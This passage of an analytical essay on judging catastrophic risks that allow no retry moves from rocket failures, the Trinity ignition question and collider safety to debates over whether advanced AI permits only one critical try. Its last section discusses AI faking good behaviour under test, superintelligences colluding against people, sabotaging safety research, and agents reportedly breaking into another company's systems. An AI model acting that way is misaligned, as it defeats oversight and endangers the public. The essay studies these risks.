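Engineers can deal with a danger in advance once they have recognized it. For example, the crew cabin on SpaceX's planned Moon lander is near the top of the 171-foot vehicle, and astronauts on the surface would have no way back in if its elevator broke. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* reports that NASA tracks this as a top risk, years before anyone is due to use the elevator on the Moon.

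Mistakes that nobody has noticed are harder to prevent. In 1999, an American Titan IV rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered one wrong number in the flight software. Testers had run the software with default values instead of the flight values, so the test could not have revealed the error. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding studied this case and more than fifty others, and concluded that human mistakes cause far more failures than defective parts do. They list the lack of whole-system testing as one of the major causes. Their conclusion about human mistakes follows partly from their definitions, since they treat the absence of an action that would have prevented the failure as its root cause, which makes nearly every failure count as human.

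First flights seem to have become safer across the industry. In Seradata's list, 8 of 12 new rockets failed on their first flight in the 1990s, but only 3 of 10 did from 2000 to 2013. The numbers are too small to be sure, but if the trend is real, one developer's failures helped lower the next developer's starting failure rate.

### How well the comparison fits AI

The figure of 1 in 10 shouldn't be applied to AI, because rockets fail often for physical reasons that have no clear counterpart in software. Every extra kilogram of structure reduces the payload, so engineers build parts with little strength to spare, and a single broken part can destroy the vehicle in seconds. An AI developer faces no such weight limit when adding monitoring or restricting what a system is allowed to do.

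AI models are also much cheaper to test than rockets. A company can run a model millions of times before releasing it, while a rocket developer may not be able to afford even one full test flight. By the formula above, three million representative trials without a failure would exclude a risk greater than about 1 in a million per trial. But the trials must be representative, as the Titan IV failure shows. Trials in a test environment provide no such bound if the dangerous behaviour could arise only in real use.

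An AI failure may be easier to miss than a rocket failure. If a system made a serious mistake that nobody noticed, its developer would count that use as a success, and a clean record would then be even weaker evidence of safety than the Shuttle's 24 flights.

The most important difference is that losing a rocket does not destroy civilization. SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, reached orbit on its fourth flight after three failures, and the company went on to build the Falcon 9. NASA could still send other spacecraft after losing ones that nobody could repair, such as Viking 1 and Mars Observer. People accept a 10 percent chance of losing a satellite because they can insure it or build another, so the historical failure rate partly reflects how much risk developers were willing to take. They would presumably work much harder to avoid a failure that could kill everyone.

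Risks seem to fall faster when the stakes are higher. Benjamin and colleagues found that known risks fell much faster on the Shuttle than on the Soyuz family of rockets, and suggest that this was largely because the Shuttle always carried people. But it carried them from its first flight, when the risk, as later reconstructed, was around 1 in 10. NASA's managers had strong reasons to protect the crew, yet they still underestimated the danger by a factor of thousands.

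The margin ratios, like the failure rates, are hard to transfer to AI. A company building new technology in a race with its competitors would belong near the bottom of the table, so its calculated risk would need multiplying by five or ten. But Benjamin and colleagues say that their ratios apply only if analysts have already calculated the known risk with a full assessment and the result agrees with long experience of similar systems. No similar systems exist for checking an estimate of catastrophic AI failure. Multiplying a guess of 1 in 1,000 by five gives 1 in 200, and multiplying a guess of 1 in a million gives 1 in 200,000, so nearly all of the answer would come from the guess.

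## The Trinity test and particle colliders: judging a risk that allows no trial

A rocket engineer who doubts a calculated risk can check the estimate by flying the rocket. Physicists have twice faced experiments that would have left nobody alive to examine the result if the worst fears about them were right. One was the Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, in New Mexico in July 1945. The other was the running of particle colliders, which smash protons or atomic nuclei together at almost the speed of light. The physicists had no earlier disasters to count, so they relied on theory and on natural events that resembled their experiments.

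### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Atomic bombs get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Light nuclei can also release energy by fusing, if they are hot enough to collide despite the electrical repulsion between them. In 1942, about eight physicists were discussing bombs at Berkeley when one of them, Edward Teller, asked whether an explosion might make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If it did, the energy released could heat the surrounding air until it fused too, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

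Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was worried enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could react in this way. In an interview with Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding it "incredibly unlikely".

The argument for safety rests on an energy balance. A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain how this applies to air:

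1. Two nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the products fly apart with up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy.
2. The products collide with other nuclei and heat them, and the nuclei pass some of the heat to electrons.
3. The hot electrons give off x-rays.
4. Air is transparent to these x-rays, so they escape and carry the energy away.

The reaction can sustain itself only if fusion supplies energy faster than the x-rays remove it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a secret 1946 report. They called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor, so a value above 1 means the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they chose pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assumed that any two nuclei that hit each other hard enough to touch would fuse.

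Even then, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, and it came that low only at about 10 MeV, a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. A bomb heats the air to a few million degrees. The hot region would also have to be large, because fusion products would escape a small one before heating it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller put the minimum radius at 57 metres. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take about a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb.

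They still ended cautiously, mentioning a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They wanted more research because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Their report came a year after the test, so in July 1945 the physicists had only earlier calculations. Teller wrote that October that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the conclusions about Trinity rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

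Later work supported the conclusion. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse and found that they fuse less readily than in the report's calculations. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood at the Livermore laboratory in California calculated that the oceans could ignite only if the water had about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb released 20 million megatons, compared with about 50 megatons for the largest bomb ever tested.

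People can therefore rule out a catastrophe before the first trial if they understand the mechanism well enough to set an upper limit on its effects. The physicists had a theory of each step, from the collisions to the x-rays, but no comparable theory exists for the behaviour of advanced AI.

### The odds attributed to Compton

Popular accounts often say that the physicists went ahead despite a small calculated chance of destroying the world. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported an interview with Compton, but writers disagree on what it was. In Horgan's version, Compton had calculated the odds of disaster as "slightly less" than one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* instead gives a number nine times as high, three in a million, and describes it as the highest risk that Compton would accept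 rather than his estimate of the risk.

Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "simply impossible". In the Nautilus article, Philip Ball questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

The figure is too doubtful to use as an estimate of the risk. It could not have come from the energy-balance argument, which compares two rates and contains no probabilities. If that argument is right, the chance of ignition is zero, so any risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

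### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024). Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands, and the authorities evacuated more than 230 people. Fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

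The usual explanation is that skilled physicists overlooked a reaction in the bomb's lithium fuel, and that this reaction more than doubled the yield. The fuel contained two isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers counted on this reaction but supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert. But a fast neutron can break lithium-7 into tritium, helium and another neutron, which can then make more tritium from lithium-6.

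*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses Castle Bravo as its main example of a calculation that failed because the model left something out. Nielsen (2026) tells the same story in *Which Future?* and is glad that the physicists made their mistake about lithium rather than nitrogen.

The lithium story is probably false. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern computer models at Los Alamos show only a small contribution from lithium-7. A colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's own models. The error does not seem to have come from physicists' ignorance of lithium-7, though they did know little about it at the time, and their estimate of how much tritium it produces rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults, perhaps in the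 equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never be fully understood. Their paper gives the modelling results without the calculations, so outsiders can't easily check them.

Castle Bravo still shows that competent physicists can badly misjudge a first test, but it is no longer good evidence that they overlooked a reaction entirely. It also shows how hard it can be to learn even from a failure that people survive, because the wrong explanation lasted for decades and appeared in internal documents at the laboratory that had designed the bomb.

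Castle Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the prediction, and an error that large would more than cancel the safety factor of 1.6 that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated. But they were looking for an upper limit on the danger, whereas Castle Bravo's designers wanted the most likely yield, an estimate that could easily be too low or too high. A bomb also could not come anywhere near the temperature at which the safety factor was that small. The conclusion about the danger could therefore hold despite errors that would make a yield prediction badly wrong.

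### Colliders and the cosmic-ray record

Half a century later, people asked whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. The worry arose first about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York, and then about the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. Critics feared three mechanisms:

- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If a collision tipped one point into a lower state, the change would spread outward at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
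- **Strange matter.** Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, called up and down. Matter that also contains "strange" quarks might be more stable. A small negatively charged clump of it, called a strangelet, could attract nuclei and convert them until it had consumed the planet.
- **Black holes.** A collision might create a microscopic black hole that grew by swallowing matter. Theory predicts that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once, but critics asked whether anyone should stake the Earth on that prediction.

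The main reply was that similar collisions happen in nature without causing such a disaster. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the atmosphere, the Moon and the stars. Many have far more energy than a collider can produce, yet the Moon has survived them. Brookhaven's safety review suggested that natural collisions would trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as RHIC would. Bethe had made a similar comparison for atomic bombs in a 1946 article, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reposted as Bethe (2020). He argued that nuclear reactions in the material around a bomb would be less frequent than those inside stars.

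The cosmic-ray argument provides something like a base rate, with billions of years of exposure and no known failures. Its weakest assumption is that natural collisions are similar enough to those in a collider. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris keeps moving fast and might pass through without interacting, whereas a head-on collision between two beams can leave debris that moves slowly enough to stay and do damage.

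In a 1999 analysis, the physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz dealt with this difference by considering cosmic rays that collide in open space. Any strangelets these collisions made would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields and end up inside new stars. Dangerous strangelets would then make stars explode, so the observed number of supernovas limits how common such strangelets can be. The physicists put the risk from RHIC below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

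Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the stated risk. They also cite the physicist Adrian Kent, who found mistakes in how different versions of the analysis stated the probability. A risk estimate of 2 in a billion requires more confidence in the argument than anyone could justify, although an error would not mean that RHIC was dangerous.

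In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes at the LHC would not endanger the Earth, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. First, several physical theories predict that such black holes would evaporate rapidly. Second, a stable black hole produced by a cosmic ray would probably carry an electric charge, which would slow it down and trap it inside the Earth or another body, so the survival of these bodies would be evidence of safety. Third, even if stable black holes had no charge, any able to consume the Earth quickly would also destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense, long before those stars reached the ages astronomers observe.

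Giddings and Mangano gave no odds in their paper. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* notes that physicists have published no probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, although Mangano mentioned one below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. An estimate that small is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord and colleagues turned this problem into a formula. A safety report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives the risk only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full risk also includes the case in which it isn't:

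P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A) is the risk if the argument is sound, P(not A) is the chance that it is flawed, and P(X|not A) is the risk if it is flawed.

Suppose the argued risk is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. Then:

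P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Changing the inputs shows which ones matter:

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
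| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 million |

Replacing one in a billion with Mangano's far smaller number makes no visible difference.

Ord and colleagues cite some evidence about how often arguments are flawed. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. Neither figure applies directly to a team of physicists whose work many others have checked, but both make a flaw rate of one in a billion hard to believe.

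Ord and colleagues admit that the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. A flaw in a proof of safety isn't evidence of danger. If the argument about white dwarfs were wrong, a disaster at the LHC would still require black holes to form, fail to evaporate and grow quickly. One physicist might put the chance of all three at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a trillion, and the formula gives no way to tell which is right.

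Ord and colleagues nevertheless used the formula to argue against relying on the LHC's safety report alone. In their illustration, society accepts an expected loss of 1,000 lives, and the report has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. Because a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the chance of disaster given a flawed report would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought assuming so low a figure without further argument would be overly bold. But a critic could reply that 0.15 percent is already a high estimate for a disaster that could happen only if so much established physics were wrong.

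*Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* points out that risk managers often can't avoid using imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to state a guess openly, but it doesn't make 1 in 1,000 more accurate than 1 in a trillion.

Another worry is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. Their answer implies that the last number should depend on how plausible the mechanism is. Strangelets are more worrying than pencils because physicists can describe, step by step, how a strangelet might destroy the Earth.

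The formula is more useful for deciding how to improve a safety case than for producing a final figure. Beyond a certain point, adding a second argument can help much more than refining the first calculation. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Arguments by physicists often share assumptions, so the gain is usually smaller. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess the risk while another tries to prove that the danger is real.

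### Why survival may be weak evidence

Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom's *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) pointed out a further difficulty with the cosmic-ray argument. Observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived, so the fact that life on Earth has lasted for nearly 4 billion years doesn't show that planet-destroying events are very rare. Even if such events destroyed most planets, anyone alive to look at the record would find none in their own planet's past.

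*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applies this idea to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. It argues that estimates based on past frequencies will systematically understate the risk of disasters that destroy observers or prevent them from evolving. The "shadow" is the part of history in which such a disaster could not have happened, because if it had, nobody would be here to study it.

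A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose a severe disaster had a probability P of striking a planet at some point in its past, and that observers would still have evolved after it with probability Q. Among planets that have observers, the share with the disaster in their past is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem (2007)* introduced an "anthropic overconfidence parameter", which is the true probability P divided by this share. If the true probability is 50 percent, the figures are:

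| Chance that observers still evolve after the disaster | Share of observers who find it in their past | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 1 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 1% | about 50 |
| 0% | 0% | infinite |

The effect is small for disasters that usually leave observers, and it grows without limit as the chance of leaving any falls to zero. On this view, a clean record is least informative about the disasters that matter most.

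### Tegmark and Bostrom's way round the problem

Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that a catastrophe would not have erased, and one source is the other planets of the solar system. If strangelets or black holes had consumed Mars, people on Earth could still have noticed, unless the same event had also destroyed the Earth. Astronomers can also see many stars more than 10 billion years old.

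This test does not work for vacuum decay. The decay spreads at the speed of light, so observers would see no sign of it before it reached them. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If the average time between catastrophes is τ, the chance that a region of space survives for a time t is e^(−t/τ). When τ is short, few regions survive for long, so most observers should live on planets that formed early.

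If τ were a billion years, for instance, a region would be about 1.7 percent as likely to last 9.1 billion years as to last 5 billion, so the Earth's late formation would be surprising. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this reasoning with a model of when habitable planets form and concluded, with 99.9 percent confidence, that such catastrophes happen less than about once per billion years. They divided this rate by Brookhaven's factor of 1,000 to get an upper bound of one in a trillion per year for colliders.

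That bound depends on the planet-formation model, Brookhaven's factor and the assumption that humans are typical observers, so the formula for flawed arguments also applies to it. More importantly, the bound covers only catastrophes that can also occur naturally. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that become possible only with certain technologies, such as nuclear war or engineered microorganisms. Cosmic rays have tested the physics of colliders for billions of years, but there has been no comparable natural test of those technologies.

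### Replies that reject the effect

Some philosophers reject the anthropic shadow altogether. They accept that nobody can observe their own extinction, but argue that survival can still be evidence. In a well-known example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but would still have good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

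The disagreement is about what counts as the evidence. If a disaster has probability P and always prevents observers, a planet avoids it with probability 1 − P. Someone who takes "our planet survived" as the evidence should favour theories in which P is low, because they made survival more likely. Someone who first assumes that observers exist gives survival a probability of 1 whatever P is, so they learn nothing about the risk. Critics of the shadow say that the second person ignores information, because observers were more likely to exist if the risk was low.

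Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that in a very large universe, some planets would have observers even if the risk were high, so it is no surprise that observers exist. Philosophers have two rules for such cases. The self-indication assumption favours theories in proportion to the number of observers they predict, and it restores the full value of survival as evidence. The self-sampling assumption treats a person as chosen at random from the observers who actually exist, and under this rule the anthropic shadow can remain. Each rule has consequences that many people find absurd, and philosophers don't agree on which is right.

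The shadow is harder to defend for dangers that began in human history. People lived before the first collider ran, so if colliders usually destroyed their planets, a larger share of all observers would live before the first collider than after it. Finding oneself alive years afterwards would then be some evidence of safety, even under the self-sampling assumption, provided that earlier people count as observers.

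The dispute makes little difference to the limit on vacuum decay. If the Earth's 4.6 billion years of survival count as ordinary evidence, they rule out an average interval between such events of less than about 1.5 billion years at 95 percent confidence. Tegmark and Bostrom's method, which avoids the selection effect, rules out intervals below 2.5 billion years.

For human-made dangers, the record is too short to be reassuring on either view. No technology has ended humanity in the 81 years since Trinity. Even if that record counts fully as evidence, the formula used for the Space Shuttle's 24 successes rules out only a constant risk above about 3.6 percent a year.

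## Whether advanced AI allows only one try

AI developers have no theory as reliable as the physics behind the Trinity test, so they learn mostly by building weaker systems and seeing what goes wrong. Some researchers fear that this method will fail once a system can overpower humanity, because people could not correct it and try again. Others expect engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with aircraft.

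### The critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known version of the first view in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that developers will at some point run an AI system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned, meaning that it does not act as people intend. They can study weaker systems beforehand, but after that point "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". Yudkowsky calls the first run of such a system the "first critical try".

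Yudkowsky expects that people would find alignment methods that work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he thinks they will have neither, because he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world about two years after the first one can.

Yudkowsky doubts that a method that worked on weak systems can be trusted to work on strong ones, which makes a critical try more worrying. Developers train a model partly by correcting its mistakes, and they can't correct a mistake that kills them. They therefore have to train it where mistakes are harmless and hope that the training still works when a mistake could be fatal. Some problems may also be absent from weaker systems. If a model is too weak to overpower its developers, for instance, they can't see what it would do if it could.

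In May 2026, Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* expanded the argument using three historical cases. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

Viking 1 worked on the surface of Mars for six years. No technician could reach it, so its engineers had designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, and the new code accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then no longer receive updates, including one to undo the mistake. The CrowdStrike outage also began with an update that cut off the normal means of repair, but technicians could reach those computers and fix them by hand.

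Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, left Earth in September 1992. It went silent 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded as the probe prepared for arrival. Engineers could test parts in a vacuum chamber but could not reproduce 11 months of slow leakage in weightlessness.

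France began building the forts of the Maginot Line in 1929, using the lessons of the First World War. Experience had made its generals confident that a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to bring up troops. In May 1940, the Germans got through before the French could respond, and France fell.

Yudkowsky argues that learning beforehand helps but may not be enough. He says Mars Observer would have failed sooner without NASA's earlier probes, tests and knowledge of physics. His claim can hold even if some errors are survivable. For example, a shoe company can redesign a shoe many times, but its founders usually get only one chance to make the company succeed before they run out of money.

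Yudkowsky chose cases that ended badly, so they can't show how often careful preparation fails. Viking 1 was partly a success, because it landed safely on Mars on NASA's first try. Early rocket flights are a better guide to how often new technology fails, and in two of the three counts described earlier, most of them succeeded.

### What earlier failures can teach

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he objects that Yudkowsky often confuses this with a different claim, that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano thinks they can learn a lot, for several reasons:

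- Researchers can create small-scale versions of alignment failures and study them. They also have standards for understanding the inside of a model that they can't yet meet, so they can tell whether they are making progress.
- Developers can keep training a system as it becomes more capable, so its alignment does not have to survive one great leap. Before anyone has an AI that could build a decisive weapon, there will be others that can do slightly less impressive things.
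- AI systems will probably be able to speed up alignment research before they are catastrophically dangerous.
- Researchers can study deception in advance. Yudkowsky fears that a system able to fake good behaviour would conceal its other problems. Christiano replies that people who fail to solve deception are lost anyway, while people who solve it can go on to study the rest.

Christiano is still very worried. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, and that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures won't force them to solve it. In his view, the lack of a second try makes the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

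*AGI Ruin* allowed that developers could gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, but was very pessimistic about how much that information would help. In 2026, Yudkowsky called it a misrepresentation to say he wanted people to learn nothing from earlier AIs. The remaining disagreement is about how much people can learn from them.

Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, suggested in 2022 that AI systems may behave deceptively before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch and correct them. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, Marks describes the problem as a series of rounds, one at each level of AI capability, each with some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe. Work on weaker systems can change that probability substantially, depending on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how similar the weaker systems are to the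 stronger ones. The rounds end when a catastrophe happens or when people have built AI systems that can safely take over the work.

If pᵢ is the risk in round i, the chance of surviving k rounds is:

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

When the risk is the same in every round, the total chance of catastrophe is:

| Risk per round | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
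| 1 in 3 | 33% | 56% | 87% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Preparation that cut the risk of catastrophe from 1 in 3 to 1 in 10 in each of five rounds would prevent a catastrophe in nearly half of all cases, but the total risk over the five rounds would still be 41 percent. Preparation can therefore be extremely valuable, as Marks says, and still leave a danger that almost nobody would accept.

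The real risk would probably vary between rounds. It might fall if early successes showed that a method was sound, as the estimated risk of a new rocket falls after a few good flights, or rise if each new system differed more from the ones people understood.

### Critical tries that go well or never happen

A critical try isn't necessarily dangerous. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out, someone who drinks from a new bottle of water gets only one try if the water is poisoned, but it almost certainly isn't. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time. Carlsmith gives the example of the Moon landing, which NASA could practise for in safer conditions. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, Apollo 10 rehearsed nearly everything except the final descent.

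Wars are also fought only once, and many are won. The German attack through the Ardennes succeeded, though it was as much a single try as the French defence. Having only one try therefore doesn't determine the odds of success, so Yudkowsky also needs to show that aligning a superintelligence is hard. He argues that current developers resemble medieval alchemists, who had recipes that worked but no theory of why. That comparison and the reasons behind it support his pessimism more than having a single try does.

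Carlsmith also asks whether a critical try has to happen. In the usual story, it comes when one AI system gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could kill or disempower everyone if it tried. People might prevent this by keeping power spread out and improving their defences, so that the rest of the world could always stop any single system.

People may need other powerful AI systems to keep each one in check, and those systems together might be able to take over if they cooperated. Even without cooperating, many of them might seize power at about the same time, for example during a war. Carlsmith thinks these dangers are harder to avoid than the rise of a single dominant system. If the attempts were spread over a longer period, people would have more time to notice and respond.

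Yudkowsky replies that several superintelligences would make a deal with one another that left humanity out. He adds that relying on them to restrain one another is also a plan that people could try only once. His second point is correct, but it doesn't show that the plan would fail. If the systems misbehaved independently, a plan that failed only when many misbehaved at once could be much safer than trusting one system. But copies of the same model might fail together, as Maersk's servers did in the NotPetya attack.

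*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) claims that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. If so, people might be able to try again even after a very bad failure.

### The case for ordinary engineering

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to develop much as electricity and the internet did, with its main effects arriving over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they give four main reasons to think people can keep it under control.

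1. Organizations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips quickly stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it power over anything important.
2. Dangerous uses develop slowly. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because safety limited how fast each round of real-world testing could expand.
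3. People can limit a system's power even if they can't limit its abilities. They can give it only the access it needs, monitor what it does, add automatic shutoffs and strengthen the infrastructure it might attack.
4. Deception is an engineering problem. Developers can look inside a system for signs of it, and better AI will improve their ability to detect it.

The first reason depends on the assumption that good behaviour in minor tasks predicts good behaviour in important ones, which Yudkowsky disputes. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples shows how the assumption can fail. The medical software company Epic made a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which wouldn't be known in time in real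 use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the case to explain why organizations are cautious, but hospitals adopted the tool despite the misleading tests. They could recover from the mistake because they could stop using it.

The third reason depends on people being able to control what a system can reach. In one case, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and broke into another company's systems. Nobody had meant to give them that access, which makes it harder to assume that organizations will always decide how much power a system has. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, September 2026) responds to such cases and describes its view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

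*AI Is Not Normal Technology* raises another objection, that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects will arrive gradually to claiming that AI is continuous with past technologies. A technology can spread slowly and still create a new kind of danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that no useful reference class exists for AI risk, so any probability is a personal judgment. They do not calculate a low risk from past technologies. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and more research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the question. However, unlike the astronomers, who knew which measurements to take, AI researchers have no agreed measurement that would settle the question.

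Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also expects people to make AI safe by ordinary engineering. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying that worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI was "like worrying turbojet engine safety in 1920". The first turbojets ran in 1937, so engineers in 1920 had none to test. He expected safety to come through "iterative refinement", as it did for cars and aircraft.

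LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave more of his reasoning in a TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*. He said it would be stupid to fill the first transatlantic jet with a thousand passengers without testing it, and that nobody would do the equivalent with AI. He also argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that developers could build in objectives that a system could not violate.

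The jet comparison depends on whether a test can include the real danger while putting few lives at risk. An airline can run such a test by flying a full-size jet across the Atlantic with only a test crew, because the engines work the same way with or without passengers. Yudkowsky objects that nobody can test a lethal level of superintelligence in a way that isn't lethal. TIME added a note to the interview saying that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that made flying safe.

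### Whether lessons carry over to stronger systems

Most of these disagreements come down to how well the lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Several things could make them less useful:

- A stronger system may have abilities that create new problems. Developers can try to produce such problems early, but only if they correctly guess what they will be. Their solution also has to work on the stronger system.
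- A system may behave differently when a failure would be costly to humans. Yudkowsky compares this to judging whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten. A dishonest borrower has good reason to return the ten.
- A new model may differ from the last one in many ways at once. A long comment on Yudkowsky's essay notes that developers often test several improvements briefly, combine them and scale up the result. In rocketry, even small design changes have caused major failures.
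- A system may change during long use. The same commenter compares running a car in a workshop for a day with driving it for ten years through Texas dust and Canadian snow. An AI system working for a long time could encounter new arguments and reach conclusions that never came up in testing.
- Developers may release new systems faster than they can explain the faults in old ones. The commenter describes wargames in which AI systems asked for a pause to make their successors safe, and the people playing company chiefs refused because competitors were catching up.

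The second problem is unusual in engineering. A dummy of the same weight can stand in for an astronaut because a rocket responds only to physical properties such as weight. An AI system might recognize a test from much subtler clues, so it is far harder to make a test realistic enough.

Lessons from earlier systems would also be more useful if AI improved in small steps, because each new system would resemble one that people had already studied. If the same flaw in training causes both minor and catastrophic failures, fixing it in a weak system could prevent both. AI systems could also do much of the safety research, and checking a proposed solution is often easier than finding one, as Christiano points out.

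Each of these advantages has a limit. Small steps don't help much if they come too quickly. German battalions entered France one after another, but the French could not rebuild their defences in between. Christiano himself expects AI could go from doing a tiny share of intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. A shared cause helps only if researchers find it, because suppressing a symptom could leave the flaw in place. Relying on AI for safety research could itself be a critical try, since a misaligned system might do the research badly on purpose.

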